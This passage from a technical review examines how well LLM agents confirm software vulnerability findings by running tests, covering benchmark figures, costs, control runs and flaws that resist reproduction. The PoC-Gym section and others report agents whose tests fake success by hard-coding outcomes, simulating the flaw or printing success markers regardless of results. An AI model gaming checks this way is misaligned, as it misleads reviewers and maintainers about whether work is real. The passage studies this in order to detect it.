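The system's precision was 98% on the two benchmarks but lower on findings from ordinary tools. Nearly every finding in the benchmarks described a real flaw, so there were few false findings to confirm by mistake. Chen and colleagues also ran six analysers, some conventional and some built on language models, and passed their most severe findings to the system. Experts then reviewed random samples of the confirmed and rejected findings. Between 75% and 80% of the sampled confirmations were correct, depending on the set of contracts.

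Because the experts also sampled the rejected findings, their results can be used to estimate *r* and *f*, the shares of real and false findings that a check keeps. In the table, each analyser's sample is weighted by the number of findings it represents, so the precision after the check differs slightly from the published figures.

| Contracts | Findings | Precision before | Precision after | Real kept (*r*) | False kept (*f*) | Factor *r*/*f* |
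|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First benchmark | 1,015 | 54% | 78% | 72% | 24% | 3 |
| Projects with audit reports | 2,577 | 13% | 78% | 68% | 3% | 24 |
| Recently published Ethereum contracts | 545 | 34% | 75% | 96% | 16% | 6 |

Running tests improved precision in all three sets, most of all where false findings were most common, but it lost about 30% of the real findings in the two older sets. In the set of audited projects, about 5% of the rejected findings were real, which came to roughly 100 real flaws because so many findings were rejected. These estimates rest on small samples. For the recent contracts, the experts found 3 real flaws among 113 rejected findings, and two or three more would noticeably lower *r*.

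The factors of 3, 6 and 24 overlap with those of the filters that only re-read code, the best of which scored between 12 and 21. The comparison is not a fair one, because the studies used different languages and findings. Still, the overlap suggests that a run-time check does not automatically separate real findings from false ones better than a capable reader with access to the whole repository.

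About a quarter of the confirmations were false even though a test had run and the system had accepted a change in a relevant value. Some errors arose because the analyser CCC describes its findings very briefly. In 14 of the 20 false confirmations of CCC's findings, the model had misunderstood the description and presumably written a working test for something other than the intended problem.

### The missing comparison

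To isolate the effect of running code, a researcher could have one model judge each finding in a fixed set twice, once by reading alone and once with the ability to run tests. Experts would establish the right answer for every finding, including those the model rejected. No published test appears to have done this, though a few come close, and each of those leaves out something important.

Le and colleagues' comparison of source code with traces, described at the start, measured only how well a model interprets a run that someone else has set up. It left out building the program and finding an input that reaches the flaw, the steps at which many runs in OpenAnt and the Python study produced no result.

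In *Verify Before You Fix*, Gajjar (2026) tested a flaw detection and repair system with and without its run-time step. A trained classifier flags files in Java, Python and C++. A small language model with 1.5 billion parameters then writes and runs tests, and the system repairs only the files with a confirmed flaw. Without the run-time step, unnecessary repairs rose by 131.7%, and the share of flaws the system resolved fell by almost 10 percentage points.

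This is a direct comparison on the same code, but removing the run-time step also removes the model's second look at each file. Gajjar did not test a version in which the model re-read the file without running anything, which would have separated the two effects. The comparison also counts repairs rather than correct verdicts. The published figures are inconsistent, because the paper also states that the run-time step avoids 73% of unnecessary repairs, so removing it should have nearly quadrupled them.

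The filtering was weak. The tests confirmed about 70% of the flagged files and rejected about 61% of the falsely flagged ones. If they also confirmed 70% of the truly vulnerable files and every false one they did not reject, the factor *r*/*f* is about 1.8, close to the roughly 1.6 for models that re-read their own findings. A very small model that runs tests may therefore filter no better than a larger model that only reads.

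The most careful experiment tested the effect of adding a reviewer rather than of running the code. In *The Model Proposes, the Code Disposes*, Moutesidis (2026) had an agent based on Claude Sonnet 5 attack a deliberately vulnerable web shop 20 times. In ten of those runs, a second model call, the verifier, reviewed the evidence for each finding before the system reported it. Moutesidis fixed the hypotheses and statistical tests in advance and shuffled the order of the runs. Median precision was 47% with the verifier and 35% without it, although the ranges overlapped. In a second study of 40 runs, the model's review accounted for the removal of findings, and the system's fixed acceptance rules removed no false positives on their own.

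The agent probed the running shop in both versions, so the gain came from adding a second reader of the run-time evidence, not from running the code. Another instance of the same model family judged which findings were real, and the planned human review was still pending. The full system kept about 94% of the findings judged real, but it did not meet the study's standard because the uncertainty range extended below 90%.

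Moutesidis also describes a failed pilot, a useful warning for anyone comparing such systems. Each version was run three times, and every run of the full system scored higher than every run without the verifier. Six runs can be split into two groups of three in 20 ways, and in two of these every run in one group beats every run in the other. Chance alone would therefore produce such a result in one comparison out of ten, and the pilot allowed ten comparisons between versions.

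Liu and Gao kept the code and the model fixed and varied only the truth, relevance and presentation of an analyser's notes. A similar test of run-time evidence could give a model the same findings with and without the results of a run.

### What running costs, and when to filter first

Pourleyli and colleagues measured the time and tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) used on the 654 Python files. Reading the files used 24.6 million tokens and took 10.5 hours. Running code to test 394 candidates used 71.7 million tokens and took 18.2 hours. This comes to about 38,000 tokens per file read and 182,000 per candidate tested, nearly five times as many. Both figures include the five repetitions. A typical attempt to test a candidate took about 25 seconds, but the slowest took more than 20 minutes.

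The prices have a similar ratio in Zheng and colleagues' study, where the model's reading cost $0.30 and took 30 seconds per candidate, and validation cost $1.79 and took 276 seconds. With an average of 188 candidates per program version, reading and validating everything would cost roughly $390 per version, compared with about $28 for Codex and $21 for Claude Code. Veritas found far more flaws, but it cost roughly $300 per known flaw found, compared with $80 for Codex and $40 for Claude Code.

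OpenAnt's eight scans cost $1,461 in total, and 73% of that went on the step in which a model explored the code around each reachable function to decide whether it was exposed. The remaining steps cost about $396 together, so running tests on 190 findings cost at most about $2 each. Conventional analysis was the cheapest filter and saved the most money. If it had not first removed 96% of the functions, deciding which ones were exposed would have cost about $23,700 instead of roughly $1,070.

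Chen and colleagues paid much less, about $0.03 per finding. They attribute the savings partly to selecting the relevant functions in advance. An agent that explored the project and planned the work itself wrote working tests almost as often, but it used about five times as many input tokens and took about 15 times as long.

Reading findings before testing them saves money if the reading removes enough of them. If reading costs *a* per finding, a test costs *b*, and reading removes a share *s* of the findings, then reading everything and testing the rest costs *a* + (1 − *s*)*b* per finding. This is less than *b* whenever *s* is greater than *a*/*b*. At Zheng and colleagues' prices, reading saves money if it removes more than 17% of the findings. OpenAnt's adversarial reading removed 49%, so on cost alone almost any competent filter is worth using.

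This arithmetic leaves out the real flaws that the filter discards, which no later test can recover. The same problem applies to the early filters. Korda and Evron do not report how many flaws were in the 61,851 functions that their first step removed. Their method finds reachable code partly by recognising common patterns in web frameworks, so it could miss an unusual entry point.

In some cases, discarding findings saves little money. At Zheng and colleagues' price of $1.79 each, running tests on all 186 findings that OpenAnt's adversarial reading rejected would have cost about $330, less than a quarter of the total bill. This is only a rough estimate because the price comes from a different kind of software. Expert time is harder to save. Chen and colleagues had experts review only samples of the analysers' findings because checking by hand takes so much work.

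## Runs that appear to confirm a flaw but do not

A crash or success message can appear to confirm a finding when it comes from the test program, an unrealistic setup or a different bug in the same software. The reviewer still has to work out what caused it before treating the finding as confirmed.

The risk of false confirmation is probably higher when a language model writes the test, because the model often works in a loop that stops as soon as a run produces the expected signal, whether or not the flaw caused that signal.

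### Tests that succeed without the flaw

*PoC-Gym* (Gezgin, Das and colleagues, 2026) measured how often runs falsely appear to confirm a flaw, using 20 known flaws in Java projects. A coding agent received the vulnerable source code and a description of the flaw, and wrote a small Java program to trigger it. The program had to finish without errors and print a success marker. The agent was told to print the marker only after a check confirmed the attack's effect. If the program failed, the agent got feedback and could try again, up to ten times.

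The researchers then recorded which lines each apparently successful program had executed and compared them with the location of the known flaw. Of 338 runs, 116 (34%) looked successful, but 51 of those (44%) never executed the vulnerable method. The other 65 covered 12 of the 20 flaws.

In most runs, the agent also received a path, found by static analysis, that an attacker's input might take to a dangerous operation. In those runs, the program counted as successful only if it reached the end of that path. The table is calculated from the published counts and rates.

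| What the agent received | Runs | Looked successful | Reached the vulnerable method | False share of apparent successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description only | 60 | 52 | 22 | 58% |
| Description and a path | 278 | 64 | 43 | 33% |

The path requirement made apparent successes rarer and more trustworthy. Gezgin and colleagues caution that the comparison is confounded, because the path changed both what the agent knew and what counted as success.

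The apparent success rate was also a poor guide to which model did best. Without a path, the small open model gpt-oss-20b seemed to succeed on 18 of the 20 flaws, one more than either GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4, but it reached the vulnerable method for 5 of them, compared with 9 for GPT-5 and 8 for Sonnet 4.

Gezgin and colleagues read the tests that had looked successful but missed the vulnerable method, and sorted the failures into categories.

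| Category | What the test did | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hard-coded | Built the expected outcome into the test | A test for Apache Dubbo, a Java framework, supplied its own script component and ran that instead of Dubbo's |
| Simulation | Rebuilt the flaw in its own code | A test for an archive library contained its own unsafe unpacking routine and never called the library's |
| Bad validation | Reported success regardless of the result | A test looked for a file that the attack should have created, then printed a success message even when the file was missing |
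| Not malicious | Used a feature as its designers intended | A test created the expected file by calling the library with legitimate arguments |
| Force-try | Called functions without a specific target | A test listed a library's methods, picked out those with likely names and called them with various arguments |

Some of these failures began before the agent wrote any code. A model turned each public description into a concrete attack goal, and in one case the goal described archive flaws in general instead of the flaw in that project. The agent then wrote a simulation that fit the general description. In another case, the model that selected the path chose one through the wrong part of the program.

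The true share of false successes is probably higher than 44%, because Gezgin and colleagues accepted any test that executed at least one line of the vulnerable method, which a harmless call would also do. However, their study is small and used models from 2025.

A test can also change the program it is supposed to attack. Chen and colleagues warn that a model may redefine a key function of a smart contract or add logic that makes the attack succeed for the wrong reason. Their system screens each test with fixed rules before running it, but they acknowledge that subtle changes may get through.

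### Misuse that no real caller would commit

Other tests do reach the real code but make it fail by misusing it. This is a familiar problem in fuzzing. A library cannot run on its own, so someone has to write a harness, a small program that turns the fuzzer's input into calls to the library's functions. If the harness skips a required setup step or releases an object too early, the library may crash. The sanitizer then reports a genuine memory error inside the library, as it did when a test passed 100 bytes directly to the 64-byte copying function.

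Automatically written harnesses cause many such crashes. According to *FuzzAgent* (2026), between 94% and nearly 100% of the crashes reported by three earlier tools were false. The FuzzAgent system, which has a model check each crash against the library's documentation and source, reduced this to 20%. In 12 of the 20 false reports that its own developers caught, the model had not found the documented rule that the harness broke. In the other 8, it had the relevant evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. The maintainers' feedback then ruled out 6 of the 108 remaining candidates, including one more case where the harness had misused the library.

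*Understanding Gaps in LLM Pipelines Towards Scalable Fuzzing Harness Generation* reports 15 real bugs and the 43 false crashes mentioned earlier, so about three quarters of the crashes were false. Besides passing wrong buffer sizes, the harnesses called internal functions before the library was in the state those functions require.

Sheng and colleagues contacted the maintainers of 50 projects on OSS-Fuzz, Google's continuous fuzzing service, about working together on harnesses and bug reports produced with AI. Of these, 58% never replied, 24% were receptive and 10% refused. The maintainers' main concern was that earlier tools had sent many reports in which the sanitizer output looked legitimate but the error came from a mistake in the harness.

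A test can also run with more privileges than the attacker has. In *SEC-bench Pro*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) had coding agents try to trigger 344 known flaws in the Linux kernel and in V8 and SpiderMonkey, the JavaScript engines of Chrome and Firefox. They first ran all the kernel tests with administrator rights. GPT-5.5 succeeded on 73 flaws that an ordinary user can trigger, but 49 of those 73 tests failed when rerun as an ordinary user, as did 43 of 46 for GPT-5.4. The tests that failed may well have triggered the right bug when run as administrator, but they did not show that an ordinary user could.

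An inaccurate copy of the target causes similar errors. Shakevsky and colleagues mention systems that depend on special hardware or another company's login service, which a test environment has to imitate. If the imitation accepts something the real component would reject, an attack may work only in the test.

### Three controls, in order

Reviewers can catch most of these false confirmations with three controls, which are extra measurements or runs that separate the claimed flaw from other causes of the signal. The controls are listed below, roughly from least to most effort.

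| Control | What a pass rules out | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The run reaches the claimed code | A success message with no attack behind it, or a flaw that exists only in the test's own code | The test may use the code normally, or misuse it |
| The signal is absent on benign input | A signal that appears whatever the input | The test may contain its own copy of the flaw, or misuse the program |
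| The signal is absent on the patched build | A signal that has nothing to do with the repair | The input may trigger another bug that the newer version also repairs |

A test that passes any one of these controls can still fail another. Suppose a test contains its own unsafe unpacking routine. The routine handles a harmless archive properly and a malicious one unsafely, so the test passes the benign-input control. It fails the check on whether the run reached the claimed code, because it never calls the library. It also fails the patched-build control, because repairing the library does not change the routine inside the test.

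A check that the claimed code ran at some point gives fairly weak evidence, because the test may call the vulnerable function harmlessly and then produce the effect by other means. *PoCGen* (Simsek, Eghbali and Pradel, 2026) uses a stricter check for JavaScript packages. When the effect occurs, the system checks that the vulnerable function is on the call stack, the list of functions that have started but not yet finished.

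Their system also rejects some tests whose own code produces the effect directly, and finally asks a model whether the test triggers the reported flaw. One of the researchers still read every accepted test to look for false positives. The system produced working tests for an average of 395 of 560 known flaws.

### Repeating published tests on repaired software

Chen (2026), in *From Runnable to Verifiable*, applied the benign-input and patched-build controls to other researchers' published tests. (This is not the Chen who led the smart-contract study.) The tests came from a 2025 project on validating vulnerabilities with language models, which covered 102 known flaws. Before running anything, Chen wrote down what effect each flaw should have.

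In 58 of the 102 cases, the test's script contained a different CVE number from the one on its folder. Chen found that some of these scripts tested the wrong flaw. For example, the folder for one flaw in Rust's standard library contained a test for another flaw in the same library.

In the main round of 87 runs, 34 produced some sign of a vulnerability, such as a crash or a success message. In 11 of the 34, the sign did not match the effect that Chen had written down. Chen then tried to repeat the tests on repaired software and got a result for 30 cases, including 4 from an earlier trial. The sign persisted in 20 of the 30. Chen also ran 19 tests with harmless input, but two had no meaningful harmless version and one could not be assessed. Of the remaining 16, 7 failed because the sign still appeared.

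The published list gives usable results on both controls for 14 cases.

| | Silent on the patched build | Still fires on the patched build |
|---|---|---|
| Silent on benign input | 4 | 3 |
| Still fires on benign input | 2 | 5 |

The two controls disagreed in 5 of the 14 cases, so neither can replace the other. In the two cases where the signal disappeared on the patched build but appeared on harmless input, the test may have detected an ordinary difference between the versions. Four cases passed both controls, but in two of them the signal did not match the expected effect, so only two cases met all of Chen's conditions.

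One of the two was a cross-site scripting flaw in Beego, a web application framework. The old version returned the attacker's text unchanged, while the repaired version encoded it so that a browser would not run it.

A published test for CVE-2020-1967, a flaw in the cryptographic library OpenSSL, appeared to confirm the flaw but did not trigger it. The real flaw lets a remote computer crash a program by sending it a malformed message while the two set up an encrypted connection. The test caused a clean crash, which matched the effect that Chen had written down in advance. But it never sent a message. According to a comment in its code, the test would "simulate" the vulnerability, and it did so by calling an OpenSSL function directly and passing a null pointer where the function expects a connection. The repaired version of OpenSSL crashed in the same way, because the repair did not address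 that misuse.

Another test, for a flaw in Rust code, deliberately caused a panic, Rust's term for a controlled abort. The test's oracle counted that panic as evidence of the flaw, so it reported success on both the vulnerable and the repaired version.

Chen also checked the verdicts that the tests' built-in oracles had printed, using the patched-build result as the right answer.

| Oracle's verdict | Signal vanished on the patched build | Signal persisted on the patched build |
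|---|---|---|
| Triggered | 6 | 11 |
| Not triggered | 4 | 9 |

The oracles therefore had a sensitivity, or recall, of 60% (6 of 10) and a specificity of 45% (9 of 20). As filters, they kept 60% of the real cases and 55% of the false ones (the false-positive rate), so *r*/*f* was about 1.1. That ratio is no better than Claude Opus 4's when Du and colleagues simply asked it whether a warning was real.

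All 30 cases behind these figures had already produced some signal, and the oracles would have scored better if the sample had included tests that did nothing. The sample is small, with a 95% range of 31% to 83% for sensitivity and 26% to 66% for specificity. All the cases came from one project, whose tests may be unusually poor. Some "patched" builds may not have contained the repair, because they relied on software archives for outdated operating systems that never received it. Chen counted these among the 20 cases in which the signal persisted, so the true number of false confirmations is probably lower.

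### What the patched-build control gets wrong

Some benchmarks use the patched build to score attempts automatically. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,507 memory flaws that OSS-Fuzz found in 188 projects. An agent receives a description of a flaw and the vulnerable code, and must produce an input that triggers the flaw. The attempt succeeds if the input causes a sanitizer crash in the vulnerable build but not in the patched one.

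This rule would have rejected the OpenSSL test, but it shows only that some difference between the two versions affects the result. In *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation*, Ding and Wu (2026) checked which defect each input triggered in one complete run of the model GLM-5.3. Of the 1,286 inputs that passed the rule, they judged that 89 triggered a defect other than the intended one and that 10 provided too little evidence to tell. Counting only the inputs judged to trigger the intended defect lowered the model's score from 85.3% to 78.8%.

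One of the 89 involved HarfBuzz, a library that arranges text on screen. The task concerned a flaw in how HarfBuzz reads the font tables used to replace one character shape with another. GLM-5.3's input contained no such table and crashed a different part of the font reader. The input passed because the repaired version also fixed that second bug.

Inputs like this expose real bugs, but a reviewer who accepts such an input as confirming the original finding would send the maintainers to the wrong part of the code.

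The mistake was more common when the task was misleading. In 110 tasks, Ding and Wu concluded that the description and the selected repair both concerned a different defect from the one that caused the original crash. In those tasks, 28 of the 70 accepted inputs (40%) triggered another defect, compared with 39 of 1,052 (4%) in tasks with no inconsistency. A vague or wrong finding may lead a model to the wrong bug in the same way.

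Ding and Wu's verdicts are uncertain. Their procedure accepted 782 inputs because the crash type and the three most recent project functions matched those in the original crash report. A DeepSeek model judged nearly all the others, and nobody has independently checked its verdicts.

The control can also reject a genuine confirmation if the repair is incomplete. Wang and colleagues found that 759 inputs crashed the repaired versions. After comparing the crash reports and inspecting the most similar ones, they identified 18 incomplete repairs and replaced those versions. Ding and Wu found few wrong rejections. Only 20 of the 149 inputs that crashed both versions appeared to trigger the intended defect.

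Lee and colleagues found many more. Their benchmark includes vulnerable, repaired and latest builds for each flaw. They compared simple rules with a language model that judges the output from all three builds. The model is also given the test's code and the expected source files, type of flaw and type of error. The table combines results from six agent configurations, which together succeeded 464 times according to the researchers' manual labels.

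| Rule for success | Accepted | Wrongly accepted | Wrongly rejected | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any crash in the vulnerable version | 581 | 117 | 0 | 80% | 100% |
| Crash in the vulnerable version, clean exit in the repaired one | 289 | 29 | 204 | 90% | 56% |
| Model judge with three builds | 455 | 4 | 13 | 99% | 97% |

The patched-build rule removed most of the false successes, but it also discarded 44% of the real ones. This happened when the repaired program stopped with a harmless error instead of exiting cleanly, when the test environment failed, or when the repaired version still contained a closely related bug. The rule is stricter than the one Wang and colleagues describe, which only requires that no sanitizer crash occur. This may explain part of the difference between the two benchmarks.

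If the input still causes a crash on the patched build, the reviewer should examine the crash rather than automatically reject the finding. If the crash occurs in the same place and for the same reason as before, the patch may be incomplete. If it occurs somewhere else, the input may trigger two bugs, and the reviewer has to decide which one the finding describes.

### When a model can judge the evidence

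The model judge's exact precision was 99.1% and its recall was 97.2%, and it outperformed both simple rules. This is good evidence that run-time confirmations can be reliable. Adding the third build to a simple rule helped much less. Lee and colleagues tried a rule that accepted a crash in the vulnerable version if either the repaired or the latest version ran cleanly, but it still accepted 61 false successes. Most of the judge's advantage seems to have come from checking the crash's location and type.

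Sanitizers made that check easier. On the two browser engines, the crash reports gave the exact file and line, and the judge made no mistakes. All 17 of its errors involved the Linux kernel, where a build sometimes failed to run or the report listed a related but different type of memory error.

Unlike a reviewer of a new finding, the judge also had confirmation that the flaw was real, its approximate location and the error it should cause. The manual labels may also favor the judge a little, because the researchers made them by inspecting its verdicts. They checked every test that it had accepted and all 132 rejected tests that had crashed the vulnerable version. All the flaws cause visible faults, usually memory errors. A login bypass produces no sanitizer report, so a model judging one would have less information. So would a small model confirming its own suspected flaws in Python code,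 as in Pourleyli and colleagues' study.

### Flaws that nobody has repaired yet

A newly found flaw has no patched build, so a reviewer cannot use that control. The reviewer can still check whether the run reached the claimed code and whether the signal disappears on harmless input, but the OpenSSL case suggests that a test can pass both checks even if it misuses a library.

Reviewers can close part of this gap by checking how the test uses the program. Sheng and colleagues' system reads a library's documentation and source to determine the order in which its functions must be called, the values they accept and which code must release each object. It then tests its own harness with inputs chosen to expose violations of these rules. These checks stopped 58 crashes caused by the harnesses themselves, 14 of them in harnesses that projects were already using.

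The researchers sent 42 bug reports to 23 projects. Maintainers fixed or confirmed 29 and rejected 2 as false. The rejected reports were 5% of the total, or 6% of the 31 with a clear outcome. This is a strong result without any patched builds, but it depends on finding the library's rules, and FuzzAgent's mistakes show that a model can miss a rule even when it is documented.

A reviewer can also compare the crash with the finding. If the model predicted a read past the end of a particular buffer, the sanitizer should report an out-of-bounds read of that buffer. A match is stronger evidence if the model made the prediction before the run. A model that sees the crash first can adjust its explanation to fit, so a match is then only weak evidence that the explanation is right.

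Another option is to run the test on the latest version and then trace the cause by hand. Wang and colleagues did this with the 759 inputs that had crashed repaired versions. Only 35 still crashed the latest versions, and tracing the causes and merging duplicates left 9 previously unknown flaws.

They also had agents search the latest versions of 431 projects without any description of a flaw. GPT-5 produced 56 crashes, from which the researchers confirmed 22 distinct flaws. GPT-4.1 produced 16 crashes, from which they confirmed 7. Some of the other crashes were presumably duplicates, so these figures do not give a false-positive rate.

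The patched-build control becomes possible once the maintainers repair the flaw. OSS-Fuzz already does this kind of check. After it reports a flaw, it tests whether the project has repaired it, but the result depends on the input it saved. Ding and Wu describe an incomplete repair in OpenSC, a set of tools for smart cards. The repair corrected one loop in the TCOS module but left a loop in another function that could also read past the end of a card's record. The saved input no longer crashed the repaired version, but a different input did.

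## What it means when a flaw cannot be reproduced

As with the saved OpenSC input, a failed run on a new finding shows only that one input, in one environment, produced nothing the oracle detected.

An agent can fail to reproduce a flaw that is certainly real. *Patch-to-PoC* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent on 100 Linux kernel flaws from KernelCTF, a Google program that rewards researchers for demonstrating working attacks. The agent, running on GPT-5.1 Codex Max, received the patch for each flaw and tried to crash the unpatched kernel in a virtual machine. It succeeded on 56. If the 100 flaws had been new findings, a reviewer who read "not reproduced" as "false" would have discarded 44 real vulnerabilities.

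A reviewer of a new finding has less to go on, because no repair exists yet to show roughly where the flaw is. When Pu and colleagues withheld only the developers' note that accompanies each repair, the success rate fell from 56% to 39%.

### Why a run can miss a real flaw

An attempt to reproduce a flaw may fail because the agent misunderstood the flaw. Pu and colleagues examined 13 flaws that had public explanations but that the agent never reproduced under any settings. In 8 of them the agent had misunderstood the cause, in 3 the environment was at fault, and in 2 the agent could not hit a very short time window. In one of the 8, the fix mentioned one kind of object in the kernel's packet filter, so the agent kept trying to corrupt that object, but the flaw actually corrupted a related object that the fix did not mention.

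A test may also never reach the flawed code. In their survey *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment*, Ding, Dong and colleagues (2026) note that fuzzers struggle when a program accepts only input with particular marker bytes, or when the flaw lies behind many nested conditions. They add that a fuzzing check depends entirely on the harness the model wrote for it.

Reaching the relevant code does not guarantee that a test will reproduce the flaw. In 29 of the failed kernel runs, the agent set breakpoints, where a debugger pauses the program, and each of these runs hit at least one. The agent chose the locations, so a hit does not prove that the run reached the faulty line. Still, reaching the right part of the program does not make a failed test much more reassuring.

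Incomplete environments cause failures that have nothing to do with the flaw. *From Assistant to Agent* (2026) describes an agent whose command failed because it passed a target's reply to a small text-processing program that was not installed. In *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs* (2026), two agents failed at cross-site scripting tasks because neither had a browser to run the script. Chen ran the official solution to one benchmark task, which should work by definition, but it failed the benchmark's own final check in that environment.

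Some flaws appear only when events happen in a particular order, which may be rare. If a flaw appears in a fraction *p* of runs, the chance that *n* independent runs all miss it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 1 in 10,000, the chance that a thousand runs all miss the flaw is about 90%, and a tester needs about 30,000 runs to reduce it to 5%. Even a crash seen once may not happen again. Shirai, Nourry and Kashiwa (2026) studied continuous fuzzing in several programming languages and found that bugs that could not be reproduced were more frequent in Go and rare in Rust.

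Finally, the oracle may fail to detect a flaw that does occur. In the published tests that Chen repeated, the built-in oracles missed 4 of 10 genuine signals. *From Assistant to Agent* lists a related failure, in which an agent gets partway through an attack but never produces the evidence the task requires. The run then counts as a failure even though it showed part of the flaw.

The record of a failed run often doesn't show why it failed. According to *A Dual-Loop Agent Framework for Automated Vulnerability Reproduction* (2026), existing systems cannot determine whether a proof of concept failed because the idea behind it was wrong or because its code had a bug. Of the 46 findings that Korda and Evron could not confirm, 24 ended as inconclusive.

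Repeating the test helps less than one might expect. Pu and colleagues ran all 100 kernel flaws a second time, and 7 of the 44 earlier failures succeeded. A third run on the remaining 37 added one more, and further runs added none. If the first failures had been bad luck, more than half of them should have succeeded at the second attempt. The agent was apparently repeating its mistakes, so five failed runs by one agent are much weaker evidence that a flaw is not real than five failures by people or systems that work differently. More time would probably not have helped either, since every failed run in the first round ended within 71 minutes, although the limit was ten hours.

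### Types of flaw that tests handle badly

Failure is also much more common for some types of flaw than for others. Besides the kernel study, the best evidence comes from *LLM Agents for Automated Web Vulnerability Reproduction* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), which collected 80 known flaws in web software and checked that each had a working proof of concept. The best agent in the study, OpenHands with Claude Sonnet 4, reproduced 22.5% of them when given three attempts at each. The table compares some of these results with those of two systems that tested their own unverified findings.

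| Type of flaw | Study | Confirmed | Known flaws only? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-bounds access, no race | Pu and colleagues | 13 of 15 (87%) | Yes |
| Use or second release of freed memory, no race | Pu and colleagues | 36 of 60 (60%) | Yes |
| Race condition | Pu and colleagues | 7 of 24 (29%) | Yes |
| Access to files outside the intended folder | Liu and colleagues | 4 of 11 (36%) | Yes |
| Access to files outside the intended folder | Korda and Evron | 16 of 18 (89%) | No |
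| Access to files outside the intended folder | Pourleyli and colleagues | 7 of 35 (20%) | No |
| Database injection | Liu and colleagues | 0 of 12 | Yes |
| Database injection | Korda and Evron | 8 of 11 (73%) | No |
| Exhausting a program's resources | Korda and Evron | 2 of 6 (33%) | No |
| Exhausting a program's resources | Pourleyli and colleagues | 27 of 49 (55%) | No |
| Weak randomness | Pourleyli and colleagues | 29 of 29 (100%) | No |

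In rows where every flaw was known to be real, the percentage is the test's recall. In the other rows, a low figure may mean that the test missed real flaws, that the findings were false, or both. The three figures for file access range from 20% to 89%, which suggests that the software and the earlier filtering matter at least as much as the type of flaw.

Some types of flaw, such as code injection, unrestricted file upload and improper input validation, had no confirmed cases in the study by Pourleyli and colleagues. The researchers accept that some real flaws may not have appeared because their containers had no outside services and only 256 MB of memory.

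In a race condition, the result depends on which of two activities finishes first. For instance, a program may check that a user is allowed to change a record and then change it, but another request may alter the record between those steps. Each step is correct by itself, so an ordinary test, which performs one action at a time, will pass. To reproduce the flaw, a tester has to make the activities overlap at the wrong moment, and the tools used to watch for the overlap can slow the program and shift that moment. In the kernel study, the agent reproduced 29% of race conditions and 64% of other flaws. Inspecting the kernel's memory through a debugger seldom helped with races, because the hard part was working out the necessary overlap and making it happen.

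Many web flaws appear only when a database, a web server and a logged-in user are all in place. The agents that Liu and colleagues tested often failed to set these up. OpenHands with Claude Sonnet 4 ran its test for 70% of the flaws but triggered only 21% of them, even though this part of the study supplied the results of the earlier steps.

A separate experiment on the 12 database injection flaws varied only the agent's login access. The agent triggered 67% of the flaws with a valid login token, 50% when it had to log in by itself, and 8% with no login information. The models date from 2025, and newer ones would presumably be better at building environments, but they still could not test a page behind a login without being given access.

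**Logic errors with no written specification.** Suppose an expenses system lets employees approve their own claims. This is a flaw only if the company requires a second person to approve them, and that requirement may not exist anywhere in the software for a test to check. Both agents in *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs* consistently missed flaws of this kind. Korda and Evron exclude many of them from their system's scope, along with departures from a protocol's specification, because finding them requires knowing what the program should do.

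Weak cryptography, by contrast, is too easy to confirm, as with the predictable random number generators that Pourleyli and colleagues tested. They also confirmed 9 of 14 cases in which a program stored passwords with too fast a hash function, which makes the passwords easier to guess. Showing harm is much harder. The tester would need to predict a value that protects something, such as a password-reset code, or recover passwords, which may take far more observation or computing power than a short test allows. Failing to do so within a few minutes is weak evidence that an attacker with a month would fail.

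A flaw can be hard to reproduce because it depends on a rare memory state. An out-of-bounds access often depends on one length or index, but an error involving freed memory depends on the program's history, because one part of the program has to free the memory and another has to use it afterwards. This difference probably explains most of the gap between 87% and 60% in the kernel study, which remained after Pu and colleagues allowed for race conditions.

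Other states are rare because reaching them takes so much input or time. GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* describes a flaw in the library libxml2 that needs more than 2 GB of input, whereas AFL, a widely used fuzzer, limits inputs to 1 MB by default. It also describes a flaw in the PDF library Poppler that appears when a counter has gone up about four billion times. The proof of concept took 12 hours to run, while a fuzzer typically allows each input 1 to 10 milliseconds.

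### Coverage, and what years of fuzzing left behind

Testers often use coverage, the share of a program's code that their tests have executed, to judge how thorough the tests are. Most fuzzers also use it to guide their search. They keep an input that reaches new code and make further variations on it, which works well as long as reaching new code brings them closer to the flaw.

Low coverage is an obvious reason to distrust a fuzzer that finds nothing. In December 2024 a GitHub researcher found 29 new vulnerabilities in GStreamer, which handles audio and video on many Linux desktops, although OSS-Fuzz had been testing it for seven years. The tests covered about 19% of its code. Coverage was higher for Poppler, at about 60%, but a document viewer built on it also relied on a library that the OSS-Fuzz build left out. A critical flaw in that library let a malicious file take over the machine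 of anyone who opened it.

High coverage does not rule out a flaw, because coverage records that a line ran but not with which values. In an example from GitHub, a web server function divides by zero when a length supplied by the visitor equals one particular number. A fuzzer ran the function 1,910 times without trying that number, yet a coverage report would mark the line with the division as tested. The usual coverage measure also ignores the order in which pieces of code run, so it can treat two runs as the same even if they leave the program in very different states.

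The best-known early case of a model finding a flaw that fuzzing had missed was in SQLite, a database engine built into many programs. Google Project Zero (2024), Google's vulnerability research team, described how Big Sleep, an agent developed with Google DeepMind, found the flaw using Gemini 1.5 Pro. The team gave the agent recent changes to SQLite and asked it to look for related mistakes that remained. The agent found a function that expected a column number of zero or more but could receive −1, a special value for a row's identifier. When that happened, the function could write just before the start of a buffer. SQLite's developers fixed the flaw on the day they received the report, before it appeared in an official release.

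The agent's first test relied on an extension that was missing from that build of SQLite, so the program exited without crashing. A system that recorded one verdict per test might have stopped there. The agent instead read the error message, looked for a built-in feature that used the same part of the code, and wrote a new test that crashed the program. The agent's early account of the suspected flaw had been vague, and the crash came from a slightly different bug. The agent could explain the cause properly only after it had seen the program fail.

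Google Project Zero then asked why fuzzing had not found such a simple crash. Years of fuzzing had never run the faulty code, because the OSS-Fuzz harness did not include the extension that contained it and another harness contained an older version of the function without the flaw. The team also fuzzed the right program for 150 processor-hours, after checking that the starting examples contained the relevant keywords, and still did not find the flaw. They concluded that a fuzzer would find it quickly only if it started from an example very close to the one that crashed, because coverage gave little guidance.

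This does not show that a model is the better tool. The team noted that AFL is a poor fit for database queries because most random changes make a query invalid. They also thought at the time that a fuzzer designed for the target would probably be at least as effective as their agent.

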